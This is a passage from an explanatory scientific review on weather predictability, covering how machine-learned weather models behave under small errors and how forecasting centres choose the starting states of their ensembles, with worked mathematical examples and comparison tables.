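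The slow part comes largely from the ocean, which warms and cools far more slowly than the air. The best-known example is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific's surface that lasts for many months and shifts rainfall and temperature patterns over much of the world. In another passage that Shen and colleagues quote, Lorenz counted it among the most prominent sources of predictability beyond a month. Part of his reasoning was that most of the weather situations the climate allows, including some that may well occur several years from now, are almost certain not to occur in the next month or two. A forecaster who can rule them out knows something climatology does not provide, even without being able to say on which day it will rain.

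## Testing the limit with weather models trained on data

Every estimate of the intrinsic limit so far has come from physics-based models, which solve equations of motion. A learned model is a neural network, a very large adjustable formula. Its developers tune it on about forty years of past weather until it can turn the current state of the atmosphere into a good estimate of the state a short time later, usually 6 to 24 hours. For a longer forecast, the computer feeds each output back in as the next input. The training data normally come from a reanalysis, a long series of analyses that a single forecasting system produces from old observations. Most developers use ECMWF's ERA5.

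Learned models now rival physics-based ones in everyday forecasting and use a small fraction of the computing power. They are also differentiable, so a computer can work backwards through a forecast and calculate how a small change to any number in the starting state would have altered the error many days later. Two researchers at the University of Washington used this property to search for starting states that give good forecasts far beyond two weeks. They found such states for every date they tried, which has reopened the debate about how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

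### Searching for a better starting state

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, worked with GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, in a small version whose grid points are one degree apart, or about 110 km at the equator. They started from the ERA5 state for a given date and then repeated four steps:

1. Run the forecast over a window, at first two days long.
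2. Measure its error against ERA5 at every six-hour step.
3. Work back through the network to find how the total error L depends on each number in the starting state x.
4. Shift every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

The method is gradient descent, and in its simplest form the fourth step is

x_new = x_old − η · ∂L/∂x

where η sets the size of the shift. After up to 100 rounds they lengthened the window by three days and continued from the improved state.

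They did this for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, with windows of up to 14 days. At ten days, the mean squared error averaged 86 per cent lower than in forecasts from the unaltered ERA5 states, equivalent to a root-mean-square error about 63 per cent lower. The reduction in mean squared error ranged from 77 to 91 per cent, so the method worked in all seasons and weather patterns. For 61 of the start times, they used more precise arithmetic and extended the window to 32 days. The anomaly correlation for the large-scale flow, measured at a height with about half the atmosphere's mass below it, then stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and some skill was still detectable at day 33.

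The changes that produced this gain were no larger than typical analysis errors. Temperatures about 1.5 km above the ground, for example, typically shifted by a third of a degree. On average, the changes strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Balloon measurements also suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5. But when Vonich and Hakim added the same average correction to every starting state, the error fell by only 1 to 2 per cent, so nearly all of the gain came from adjustments specific to each date.

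One possible explanation for the low errors is blurring. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (2026) why learned models tend to blur. A forecast that puts a sharp storm in the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the storm was and once where the forecast put it. Training on squared error therefore favours a smooth average of the possible outcomes. To check for blurring, Vonich and Hakim separated errors in the part of the forecast pattern that matched the real pattern from errors in the part unrelated to it. They also compared the overall strength of the forecast's highs and lows with ERA5's. The match with the real pattern improved greatly, and the highs and lows kept roughly their proper strength for most variables, though humidity was smoothed the most.

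They also repeated the exercise for twelve dates, taking both the starting states and the later weather from a second reanalysis, MERRA-2. The improvements were as large or slightly larger, so the result does not depend on scoring GraphCast against the dataset it was trained on.

### What hindsight can find

Nobody could use this method to make a forecast, because its second step requires the weather being predicted. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and describe their result as proof that such starting states exist. Still, the 27.5 days of useful skill all lie inside the 32-day window to which they fitted the starting state. In the 14-day fits, errors after day 14 grew about as fast as an ordinary forecast's do at earlier lead times, and the advantage had gone by about day 30. This is not a demanding test of the limit, since the errors at day 14 were already about as large as those of an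 ordinary five-day forecast.

The map 4x(1 − x) shows why a run can closely fit later values that could not have been forecast. Suppose someone records only whether x is above or below one half at each step. Because each step doubles the angle θ, each record halves the range of starting angles that could have produced the sequence, and twenty records locate the starting angle to within a millionth of its range. A run from that angle will reproduce all twenty records, although a measurement of the starting x accurate to one part in a hundred would have allowed a forecast of only six or seven steps. The later values contain information about the start that the original measurement did not, and gradient descent extracts the same kind of information from the later weather.

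GraphCast is chaotic too. When Vonich and Hakim ran it from pairs of almost identical states, the differences shrank at first and then, from about day 3, doubled roughly once a day. At that rate, following a particular course of the weather to day 32 instead of day 14 requires a starting state about 260,000 (2¹⁸) times as precise. This fits their experience that longer windows needed ever finer adjustments, which forced them to switch to more precise arithmetic. If GraphCast were a perfect model of the atmosphere, a real 32-day forecast would need similarly precise observations.

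However, their case for a longer limit does not depend on such observations being possible. GraphCast's grid is far too coarse to represent a thunderstorm. They reason that if small-scale errors ruin the large-scale forecast within two weeks, no starting state in such a model should be able to follow the real atmosphere for a month. Some starting states do, so small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. This argument deserves to be taken seriously because the target was the observed weather and not another run of the same model.

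The weakness in the argument is shadowing. Just as an exact trajectory could stay close to Lorenz's rounded run, a coarse model may have a trajectory that stays close to the real large-scale flow, even if thunderstorms push that flow slightly every few hours. With hindsight, researchers can pick out the starting state that happens to allow for all the pushes, even if nobody could have known them in advance. However, a 2001 study by David Orrell and colleagues found that model error limits how closely and for how long any run can follow the real weather. A month-long match is therefore a good sign for GraphCast and suggests that the pushes are fairly small, but it does not measure how fast an unknown error grows.

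### Whether the starting states were really better

If the adjusted states improved GraphCast's forecasts only because they were closer to the truth, they should improve any good model's forecasts. Vonich and Hakim tried all 732 of them in Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different design and a 24-hour step. The gain peaked on day 4 at 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast on the same day, and some forecasts became worse. Part of the difference is technical, because GraphCast needs two starting states six hours apart, while Pangu-Weather accepts only one and takes no information about vertical motion. Even so, much of the improvement in GraphCast evidently came from compensating for that model's faults. In an earlier case study of the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, the two models had improved by similar amounts. The same researchers had taken this as a sign that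 model error was not critical, but the larger sample did not support that interpretation.

In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and adjusted the model instead. For each of 36 dates in 2017, they fitted a small correction to GraphCast's internal settings. A correction of about 90,000 numbers, a quarter of one per cent of the model's total, reduced the ten-day error by 86 per cent, about as much as they had achieved by adjusting the starting state. When they adjusted both together, they could shift almost the whole correction from one to the other with little effect on the fit. One therefore cannot tell from a close fit whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

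They then used Pangu-Weather to separate the two, accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. Otherwise, only the correction to GraphCast could change. The table shows the reduction in root-mean-square error for the mid-level flow, averaged over ten days.

| | Any change that helps GraphCast | Only changes that help both models |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, new starting state only | 79% | 31% |
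| Pangu-Weather, new starting state | 14% | 21% |
| GraphCast, new starting state and model correction | – | 75% |

Under the stricter rule, the starting state alone gives GraphCast less than half of its former improvement, and adding the model correction recovers most of the rest. Even the 31 per cent may overstate the gain from better starting states, because both models were trained on ERA5 and could share its errors.

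Vonich and Hakim also fitted a separate model correction for each day of the forecast, which reduced GraphCast's overall error by 87 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for a new starting state. Giving the fit more freedom brings it closer to the observed weather. They cannot say when it stops capturing something real about the atmosphere and starts overfitting, which means matching the weather of those ten days with whatever adjustments happen to work. They now write that this "raises uncertainty" about their earlier reading of the 30-day result as evidence for a longer intrinsic limit. Beucler and colleagues are similarly careful in their review, describing predictability beyond two weeks as something that can arise "within AI models" when researchers optimise the starting state.

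### Tiny errors in learned models

Researchers can also run ordinary twin experiments with learned models. In a 2023 pilot study of Pangu-Weather, Selz and Craig found none of the rapid early error growth that physics-based models produce. Their 2026 study compared six learned models with the physics-based ICON. They ran each model from the same five starting states, which differed by only a thousandth of the current uncertainty in the analysis.

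They looked for six signs of the butterfly effect. Five are familiar from the physics-based experiments: early error growth is very fast, it happens at the smallest scales, it happens where it is raining, it acts mainly through the winds that spread out from storms, and the forecast horizon levels off. The sixth is that the errors form a pattern unlike that of an operational ensemble.

In ICON on a 2.5 km grid, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. Versions with coarser grids, up to 80 km, showed weaker growth but the same general behaviour. The 80 km version is about as smooth as most of the learned models, so smoothness alone cannot explain why the learned models behaved so differently. Some of the learned models' results also depended on whether they ran on a CPU or a GPU.

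| Model | Processor | Early growth of tiny errors | Horizon as the initial error shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | CPU | Very fast, in areas of rain | Levels off at 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora | GPU | Slow or none | Keeps lengthening |
| FourCastNet, NeuralGCM | CPU | Slow or none | Keeps lengthening |
| FourCastNet, GenCast | GPU | Slightly faster, from noise | Bends only at the very smallest errors |
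| NeuralGCM | GPU | Fast, from noise | Levels off at about 17 days |
| GraphCast | CPU | Fast, from noise | Levels off at about 17 days |
| GraphCast | GPU | Fastest of the learned models, from noise | Levels off at about 15 days |

The noise probably comes from arithmetic on GPUs, where these models round numbers more coarsely and the same calculation can give slightly different answers on different runs. Either effect can be larger than the perturbations in this experiment. The resulting differences spread fairly evenly over the globe instead of following the rain, and at small scales they stopped growing at less than a tenth of the level at which real forecast errors would saturate. On a CPU, the fast growth disappeared completely in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM. Rounding, rather than thunderstorms, produced GraphCast's limit of 15 days, even though it resembles the accepted figure.

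After about two days, errors grew at a similar rate in all the models, learned or physics-based. Learned models therefore seem to handle errors as large as those in today's forecasts, and Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasting. They consider physics-based models more reliable for research on the intrinsic limit. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that learned models lack the rapid early growth because it matters little to the large-scale atmosphere. The evidence favours Selz and Craig, because ICON's results were consistent at every resolution, whereas results differed between the learned models and, in three cases, between runs of the same model on different processors.

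### Why the effect is missing

The six learned models have very different designs, which suggests that something they share is the cause. Selz and Craig think it is the training data and the way developers score the models during training. The errors in the training analyses are about a thousand times as large as the perturbations in the experiment, so no network could learn the effect of such a small difference from them. Most of the models also learned to minimise an average error, which they did best by predicting something close to the average outcome of all the true states that an analysis might represent. A model trained in this way should give almost the same forecast from two almost identical states.

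Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also blame the data, but for being coarse, meaning that they leave out small or fast motions or some of the variables. They blame this coarseness whether or not the data contain errors. Their most surprising evidence comes from networks trained to run backwards, predicting yesterday's weather from today's. With ERA5 data, forward forecasts kept an anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 9.1 days, and backward forecasts did so for 6.5 days.

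Calculating the weather backwards should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing erase small differences as time passes, so a calculation in reverse has to magnify them. When heat flows along a rod, for example, a ripple in the temperature with wavenumber k fades in proportion to e^(−κk²t), where κ measures how readily heat spreads. In reverse it grows as e^(κk²t). A ripple half as wide grows four times as fast, so the smallest errors in the data soon overwhelm the answer. A network that can run backwards for six days must have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, with much less of the small-scale motion that would make the reverse calculation unstable.

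To find out which feature of the data was responsible, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used Lorenz 96, a set of equations that Lorenz devised as a simple model of the atmosphere. It has 8 slow variables representing large-scale weather, each linked to 32 fast ones representing small-scale motions. They trained twelve networks of the same design to minimise squared error, six to run forwards in time and six to run backwards. Some used only the slow variables and others used all 264. The interval between successive states was one, five or ten of the time steps used to solve the equations.

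The networks with the coarsest data behaved like learned weather models. They forecast well and could run backwards, and smaller errors did not grow faster. In the coarsest network, errors in the slow variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate. With complete data, tiny errors grew very rapidly and the backward runs blew up, as they do in the equations, but forecasts of the slow variables became about seven times less accurate.

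These results count against part of Selz and Craig's explanation. The Lorenz 96 data contain no analysis errors, yet the effect disappeared when the data were coarse. Networks trained on squared error reproduced rapid growth when the data were complete, so the scoring method is unlikely to be the main cause. However, the experiment does not show that analysis errors are harmless, and ERA5 is both coarse and inaccurate compared with the complete Lorenz 96 data. The two explanations also overlap. Selz and Craig suggest that training on one long, detailed simulation, in which every state is known exactly, might in theory restore the effect, and the complete Lorenz 96 data are a small-scale version of such a simulation.

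The last comparison used the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which have time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step became shorter, tiny errors grew faster and more like those in ICON, while the length of a useful forecast fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. As with Lorenz 96, Hassanzadeh and colleagues see a trade-off in which more complete data make a model behave more physically but forecast less well.

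The loss of skill may also come from small mistakes building up over more steps, since a ten-day forecast takes 10 steps with the 24-hour version and 240 with the hourly one. Pangu-Weather's developers intended the short-step versions only to fill in the hours between longer steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that the hourly version can become unstable towards the poles, so they left out the high latitudes. They also report that it generates too much variation at the smallest scales and that its early errors do not reliably appear where it is raining, and they say they are not claiming to have found the real butterfly effect. They did rule out random processor noise, since runs from identical states stayed identical. In Lorenz 96, short steps did not bring back the rapid growth if the fast variables were missing, so the number of steps alone cannot explain the growth there, but whether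 it can in Pangu-Weather is still unknown.

If they are right about coarse data, this would help explain why learned models forecast so well. A learned model can represent the average influence of small motions on large ones without simulating the small motions, so it avoids the errors that come with them. But the small motions still affect the real weather, and a model that leaves them out has no information about what they will do on a particular day.

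### Energy at different scales

GenCast belongs to a newer type of learned model, which uses random numbers to produce many forecasts from one starting state. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four models of this type with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They used 50 members and a five-day forecast from the June 2021 date that Selz and Craig had chosen. In all four models, the spread in patterns about 4,000 km across or larger soon grew at a realistic rate.

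At scales of about 400 km, the experiment could test only one of the four models for rapid growth of small differences. The members of GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS already differed as much as they could at that scale when the comparison began, so the experiment could not show whether much smaller differences would have grown rapidly. NeuralGCM, which solves equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for the rest, started with less than a tenth of the spread in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Its spread did not grow fast enough to reach the same level, so it failed to reproduce the rapid growth expected at small scales.

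Chen and colleagues also examined how the wind's kinetic energy moved between scales. They expected a net transfer from smaller to larger scales, and in the physics-based ensemble the small scales did lose energy over four and a half days. NeuralGCM showed a similar loss, although it had too little energy at small scales. GenCast and AIFS-ENS gained energy there instead, possibly because they draw random numbers independently at every point. FourCastNet 3 showed little net change. GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3 all had realistic amounts of energy at each scale, so that common check can miss errors in how a model transfers energy between scales.

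Chen and colleagues studied a single date and measured how much energy each scale gained or lost, which is only indirect evidence of where the energy went. The result still matters because the butterfly effect is about how small scales influence large ones. If a model gets the exchange between scales wrong, its agreement or disagreement with the two-week limit is weak evidence for or against that limit.

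### Which results tell us about the atmosphere

In learned models, the error growth that a twin experiment measures depends on the training data, the time step and sometimes the processor, so these experiments are not evidence for or against a two-week limit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that a learned model that disagrees with a physics-based one is not necessarily wrong, since most of what meteorologists believe about error growth comes from simulations that are also flawed. That is reasonable, but in their own Lorenz 96 experiment, where the true error growth is known, the networks that forecast best had badly wrong error growth rates. Good forecasts from a model, including GraphCast, are therefore not evidence that it has the right intrinsic limit.

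Because ERA5 and MERRA-2 describe weather that really happened, the month-long fits make it less plausible that small-scale disturbances in the atmosphere routinely push the large-scale flow off every path a coarse model could follow. The fits do not test the behavior of individual storms, which the one-degree grid cannot represent, or show how accurately a forecaster would need to know the starting state.

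A more direct test would fit the starting state only to weather that had already happened, then run the forecast from there. If such forecasts kept their skill well beyond two weeks, that would be strong evidence that the physics-based estimates of the limit are too short. Vonich and Hakim leave to future research the question of whether anyone can identify such starting states in real time.

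## Choosing the starting states of an ensemble

In practice, forecasters have to estimate the starting state from observations of past weather. Many states besides their estimate, the analysis, would fit the same observations almost as well, and any of them could be closer to the truth. Each state contains nearly nine billion numbers, so with 50 altered forecasts ECMWF can try only a tiny share of the ways the analysis might be wrong.

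Some weather centres alter the analysis in ways that resemble the errors it probably contains. Others look for the alterations that will grow fastest, because fast-growing errors do the most damage to forecasts. Meteorologists have argued about the two approaches since the first operational ensembles began in 1992.

### Forecasting a probability distribution

Ensembles are a practical substitute for a more ambitious method, which Edward Epstein proposed in *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969). Epstein assumed that the laws of the atmosphere are deterministic but replaced the single starting state with a probability distribution over possible states. Each state follows its own trajectory and carries its share of the probability with it. The Liouville equation describes exactly how the distribution changes over time, but Leutbecher and Palmer (2008), in *Ensemble forecasting*, call solving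 it numerically impractical even for a system of 100 variables.

Epstein therefore followed only a summary of the distribution. As Lewis (2014), in *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction*, describes, the method calculates how the mean and variance of each variable change, along with the covariances, which measure how far pairs of variables rise and fall together. The map 4x(1 − x) shows why the variance matters even to someone who only wants the mean. If x has mean m and variance s², the average of x² is m² + s², so the mean after one step is

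4m(1 − m) − 4s²

An ordinary forecast starts from m and leaves out the last term. With m = 0.5 and s = 0.1, it gives 1, but the true mean is 0.96. Calculating the mean at the next step requires the new variance, which depends on the averages of x³ and x⁴, and later steps require averages of still higher powers. Epstein had to use an approximation to end this sequence.

The computation required was an even bigger obstacle, according to a historical review presented at ECMWF. A model with N variables has about N²/2 variances and covariances, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ for ECMWF's present model.

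In 1974 C. E. Leith studied Monte Carlo forecasting, which takes less computation. The forecaster draws a few starting states at random from the distribution, runs an ordinary forecast from each and takes the mean and spread of the results. If the N members and the real atmosphere are all independent draws from one distribution with variance σ², the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is σ²(1 + 1/N). That is 2σ² for one member and 1.1σ² for ten, so ten members provide most of the possible improvement in the mean. Buizza (2018), in *Introduction to the special issue on “25 years of ensemble forecasting”*, credits Leith with the estimate that a good ensemble mean needs at least about ten members.

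Leith's method works only if forecasters know which distribution to draw the starting states from. For the atmosphere, they know it only roughly, because they don't fully know the errors in the observations and the model.

### Why random noise does not work

The simplest way to alter an analysis is to add an independent random number at every grid point. Tony Hollingsworth tried this at ECMWF in 1979, and the ensemble members hardly separated. Molteni, in *Representing uncertainty in initial conditions*, explains that the procedure then used to remove unrealistic waves from the starting state also removed most of the noise. Palmer, in *The ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (2018), attributes this to the model's diffusion, an artificial smoothing of the smallest features, which made the noise die away exponentially.

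Random noise grew rapidly in Judt's experiment, but that model's grid was fine enough to simulate thunderstorms, and the global models of 1979 were far too coarse for that.

Random noise also puts much of its variance into directions in which errors do not grow. As an invented example, suppose that a state can vary in a million independent directions and that errors grow in only 100 of them. Evenly spread noise puts a ten-thousandth of its variance into those 100 directions, so the growing part has a hundredth of the noise's total amplitude. If that part doubles every two days, it takes about 13 days to become as large as the original noise. Real analysis errors start with a larger growing part, because the earlier forecasts that go into the analysis have already amplified it.

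Forecasters therefore tried using differences the forecasting system had produced itself. In a lagged ensemble, each member starts from a different recent analysis. Molteni and his colleagues ran such ensembles at ECMWF in 1984, with nine members started six hours apart. From November 1985, the Met Office used seven forecasts started 12 hours apart for its monthly outlooks, and Palmer believes this was the first real-time probabilistic ensemble to use numerical models of the atmosphere. But the spread of lagged ensembles grew more slowly than the forecast errors. Making the ensembles much larger also required using old analyses. With 30 members started six hours apart, the oldest would start from an analysis more than a week old.

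### Breeding

Zoltan Toth and Eugenia Kalnay developed a method called breeding for the American centre now known as the National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP). Kalnay, Corazza and Cai, in *Are Bred Vectors the Same as Lyapunov Vectors?*, set out the steps:

1. Add a small arbitrary perturbation to the analysis.
2. Run the model for a short time, typically 6 to 24 hours, from both the altered and the unaltered state.
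3. Subtract one forecast from the other.
4. Shrink the difference back to the original size, add it to the next analysis and return to step 2.

After three to five days of this, fast-growing patterns dominate the difference, which is then called a bred vector. Different initial perturbations lead to different bred vectors. Adding each bred vector to the analysis gives one ensemble member, and subtracting it gives another.

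The only important setting is the size to which step 4 shrinks the difference. When this size matched typical analysis errors, bred vectors grew by a factor of about 1.5 a day, doubling in 1.7 days. When it was hundreds of times smaller, they grew about ten times as fast, and tropical convection dominated them. Smaller errors also grew faster in the twin experiments. Kalnay and colleagues consider this dependence on size an advantage of breeding. Differences due to convection stop growing while they are still small, so a realistic size filters them out and leaves the patterns that matter for the next several days.

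The argument for breeding is that the analysis goes through a similar cycle. New observations reduce the error in the previous forecast but do not remove it, and the remaining error grows in the next forecast. After many rounds, the surviving error should consist largely of patterns that have recently been growing. Kalnay and colleagues support this with results from a simulated atmosphere, where the true errors are known. In most areas, a combination of ten bred vectors matched the error of the short forecast with a pattern correlation of at least 0.985. Ten adjustable patterns can fit a small area flexibly, so this figure exaggerates how closely any single bred vector matches the error. However, Kalnay and colleagues report that individual bred vectors also looked similar to the error.

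### Singular vectors

Breeding picks out errors that have grown recently. Singular vectors are the errors that will grow most over a chosen period ahead, such as the next two days.

The calculation is easiest to follow with two variables. Suppose that over one period a small error (x, y) turns into (x + 4y, 0.5y). In matrix form, the error is multiplied by

A = [[1, 4], [0, 0.5]]

where each inner bracket is a row. The traditional test of stability looks for eigenvectors, which are patterns that change in size but not in shape. The error (1, 0) stays as it is, and (8, −1) becomes (4, −0.5), half as large. These two factors, 1 and 0.5, are the eigenvalues. Neither is greater than 1, so it looks as though no error can grow. Yet (0, 1) becomes (4, 0.5), which is four times as long.

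This can happen because the two eigenvectors point in nearly the same direction. The error (0, 1) equals 8 × (1, 0) minus (8, −1), so it is the small difference between two long vectors. After one period the second vector has halved, so it cancels much less of the first.

To find the largest possible growth, take an error v of length 1. Its squared length after one period is

|Av|² = vᵀAᵀAv, with AᵀA = [[1, 4], [4, 16.25]]

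Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The squared length is greatest when v is the eigenvector of AᵀA with the larger eigenvalue. The eigenvalues satisfy

λ² − 17.25λ + 0.25 = 0

which gives 17.24 and 0.0145. Their square roots, 4.15 and 0.12, are the singular values of A. The leading singular vector is (0.24, 0.97), and it turns into (4.12, 0.49), so this error grows about 4.15-fold.

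Possible starting errors that fill a circle of radius 1 end up filling a thin ellipse that extends 4.15 units from its centre in one direction and 0.12 in the other. The leading singular vector is the starting error that ends at the tip of the ellipse. Two members, one with this error added and one with it subtracted, therefore cover nearly the full range of outcomes.

Breeding in the same system settles on a very different perturbation, (1, 0), which does not grow at all. An initial perturbation of (0, 1) grows by factors of 4.03, 1.49, 1.17 and 1.07 in successive periods as it approaches that direction. Bred vectors in the atmosphere do keep growing, because the atmosphere has patterns that amplify persistently and because the matrix changes with the weather. But the example shows that a method relying on past growth can miss faster growth to come.

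Palmer came across this kind of growth when he found that disturbances grew more strongly in one version of the winter flow over the Pacific and North America than in another, although the eigenvalues implied the opposite. He suspected a bug for some weeks, until he remembered a seminar in which Brian Farrell had explained how errors can grow temporarily even when every eigenvector is decaying. Such growth can happen wherever the wind changes with height or from place to place, so it is common in the atmosphere.

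A weather model's matrix is far too large to write down, so the computer uses two programs instead. The tangent-linear model carries a small error forward, which multiplies it by A. The adjoint model works backwards from the end, which multiplies by Aᵀ. Vonich and Hakim did the same kind of backward calculation with GraphCast. Running the two programs in turn repeatedly multiplies a first guess by AᵀA until the fastest-growing pattern dominates. In the small example, one round turns the guess (1, 0) into (1, 4), whose direction is within a quarter of a degree of the right one. The method assumes that doubling an error doubles its effect. Leutbecher and Palmer say that, for typical analysis errors, this holds for one or two days at scales of hundreds of kilometres.

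For this version of its ensemble, ECMWF calculated the 50 leading singular vectors for each hemisphere over the next 48 hours, on a grid of about 300 km. It added 50 more that it had calculated two days earlier and carried forward, to represent broader, slower-growing errors. It then combined these patterns using random weights, and added each combination to the analysis for one member and subtracted it for another. The changes in temperature were typically about half a degree, with peaks of two degrees. ECMWF chose the overall size of the changes by trial and error, to give the ensemble a suitable spread later in the forecast.

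### Why the first two ensembles differed

ECMWF and NCEP both started operational ensembles in late 1992. Buizza, Alonso-Balmaseda and colleagues (2017), in *Twenty-five years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF*, report that ECMWF completed its first run on 24 November. The ensemble had 33 members with a grid spacing of about 200 km. It ran three times a week and forecast ten days ahead.

The choice of method depended partly on software. Singular vectors need an adjoint model, and ECMWF had developed one for a new data assimilation method that fits a model run to several hours of observations. Palmer says no other operational centre had one at the time. Breeding needs only the ordinary forecast model, and once an ensemble is running, the differences between its members can supply the new perturbations without extra model runs.

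Palmer also objected to breeding on scientific grounds. Breeding shrinks the large and small features of a perturbation equally, but observations correct errors much better when the errors are broader than the gaps between observing sites. Palmer therefore expected analysis errors to be concentrated at small scales. Singular vectors start at those scales and grow into errors in whole weather systems within two days. This growth also helped to compensate for the damping in the model.

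### Altering the observations

Canada introduced a third method in the mid-1990s. Its designers simulated the way errors get into an analysis in the first place:

1. Start with several slightly different analyses.
2. Run a short forecast from each to the next analysis time.
3. Make a separate copy of the new observations for each forecast, and add random errors as large as those the instruments typically make.
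4. Combine each forecast with its own copy to make a new analysis, and repeat.

This procedure is called an ensemble of data assimilations. The analyses differ most where observations are sparse and on days when the short forecasts are uncertain. Neither breeding nor singular vectors, as the centres first used them, had this property.

An ensemble Kalman filter also uses the spread of the short forecasts to decide how much weight to give a new observation. For a single temperature, suppose that the members' forecasts have mean x_f and variance P, and that the observation y has error variance R. The new estimate is

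x_a = x_f + K(y − x_f), with K = P/(P + R)

If the members average 10 degrees with a variance P of 4, and a thermometer with an error variance R of 1 reads 13, then K is 0.8 and the new estimate is 12.4 degrees. The variance should fall to (1 − K)P, or 0.8. But if every member used the same reading, it would fall to (1 − K)²P, or 0.16, and the ensemble would greatly understate the uncertainty. Adding a different random error to each member's reading contributes K²R, or 0.64, which brings the variance back to 0.8. Hamill, Whitaker and Snyder, in *Generating Initial Conditions for Ensemble Forecasts*, use a variant that needs no random errors. It corrects the mean with K and each member's deviation from the mean with a smaller weight.

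The filter can also correct temperature estimates for places that have no thermometer. If members that are warm here are usually warm in the next valley too, with a covariance of 2, the same reading raises the estimate there by 2/(4 + 1) × 3, or 1.2 degrees. The covariance reflects that day's weather rather than a long-term average.

However, a small ensemble also contains chance correlations. With 50 members, two unrelated temperatures typically have a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative, so a thermometer in Paris could alter the analysis for Tokyo. Developers prevent this by reducing the covariances with distance, to zero at 5,000 km in the experiment by Hamill, Whitaker and Snyder. They also increase the spread slightly before each analysis, because otherwise the members can become so similar that the filter gives almost no weight to new observations.

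### Likely errors or fast-growing ones

The 4.15-fold growth in the small example depends on treating errors in x and y as equally likely. If the observations measure y ten times as accurately as x, the fastest-growing error, which is mainly in y, is very unlikely to occur at its full size. The largest final error that a starting error of typical size can produce then falls from 4.15 to 1.08. A search for fast-growing errors can therefore be misleading unless it accounts for which errors are likely.

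In theory, forecasters can do both by measuring the size of each starting error against the statistics of analysis errors. ECMWF measured it by energy instead, which puts wind and temperature on a common scale but doesn't account for where the observations are. Palmer cites studies in which energy was a good approximation. When ECMWF tried statistics from its data assimilation system, the forecasts did not improve. However, Leutbecher and Palmer note that those statistics were partly fixed and might have missed day-to-day variations.

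Hamill, Snyder and Morss (2000), in *A Comparison of Probabilistic Forecasts from Bred, Singular-Vector, and Perturbed Observation Ensembles*, compared the three methods in a simplified atmosphere. One model run served as the truth, and the same model made the forecasts, so there was no model error. They ran 25-member ensembles from 20 dates. The table shows how well each ensemble predicted whether the mid-level wind would exceed 60 metres per second, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the wind exceeded that speed and 0 if it did not, so lower is better.

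| Starting states | Brier score, day 1 | Brier score, day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed observations | 0.0215 | 0.0502 |
| Perturbed observations, centred on the control analysis | 0.0280 | 0.0603 |
| Singular vectors | 0.0274 | 0.0636 |
| Bred vectors | 0.0290 | 0.0615 |

Perturbed observations clearly did best, but mainly because the average of the 25 analyses was more accurate than the single control analysis used for the other two methods. When Hamill and colleagues centred the same perturbations on the control analysis, the scores were no longer significantly better than with breeding or singular vectors. The remaining advantage was that the spread was larger on days when the error was larger.

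The experiment favoured perturbed observations by assuming a perfect model and exact knowledge of the observation errors. The singular vectors were also approximate and contained extra noise during the first two days. The more realistic spread was mainly an early advantage, and Leutbecher and Palmer note in their summary of the experiment that the methods differed little in this respect by about day 5.

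As evidence, Palmer cites operational forecasts from 2017, in which the spread of ECMWF's ensemble closely matched the error of its mean for the large-scale flow. The American and British ensembles, which did not use singular vectors, had too little spread, but Palmer acknowledges that they also differed from ECMWF's in many other ways. Removing the singular vectors from ECMWF's own ensemble is a better test, and this made the spread much too small, even though the ensemble still used perturbed observations.

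This shows that the ensemble needed the singular vectors to spread realistically, but not that real analysis errors look like singular vectors. If ECMWF underestimated the errors in its observations or its model, fast-growing perturbations would supply the missing spread whatever the real errors looked like. Leutbecher and Palmer defend the method on similar grounds, arguing that conventional error estimates are too low. The evidence suggests that sampling the likely errors is better when forecasters know them well, and that singular vectors are a useful remedy when they do not.

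Most centres have moved towards sampling the likely errors without entirely giving up the other approach. Buizza writes in *The ECMWF initial ensemble perturbation strategy* that in November 2022 ECMWF was using singular vectors together with an ensemble of data assimilations. This combination had made ECMWF's probabilities more reliable, especially early in the forecast. According to Buizza's 2018 survey, Japan also combined singular vectors with a type of ensemble Kalman filter, Canada and South Korea used Kalman filters alone, and China used breeding. By 2008, NCEP had replaced simple breeding with a related method that transforms all the perturbations together.

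A more radical criticism comes from Toth, one of the inventors of breeding. Feng, Toth and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Forecasting*, point out that in a space with very many dimensions, a random perturbation is almost always nearly at right angles to the actual error. In 150 dimensions, the correlation between two random directions is typically about 0.08. A perturbation as large as the control's error therefore makes a member's error about 41 per cent larger than the control's (a factor of √2), and practically no member moves close to the truth. They found that members of the American ensemble remained less accurate than the control until the medium range. They estimate that every product of the ensemble loses 18 hours' worth of forecast information as a result, and they ask whether adding statistics of past errors to a single forecast could provide equally good probabilities with much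 less computing.

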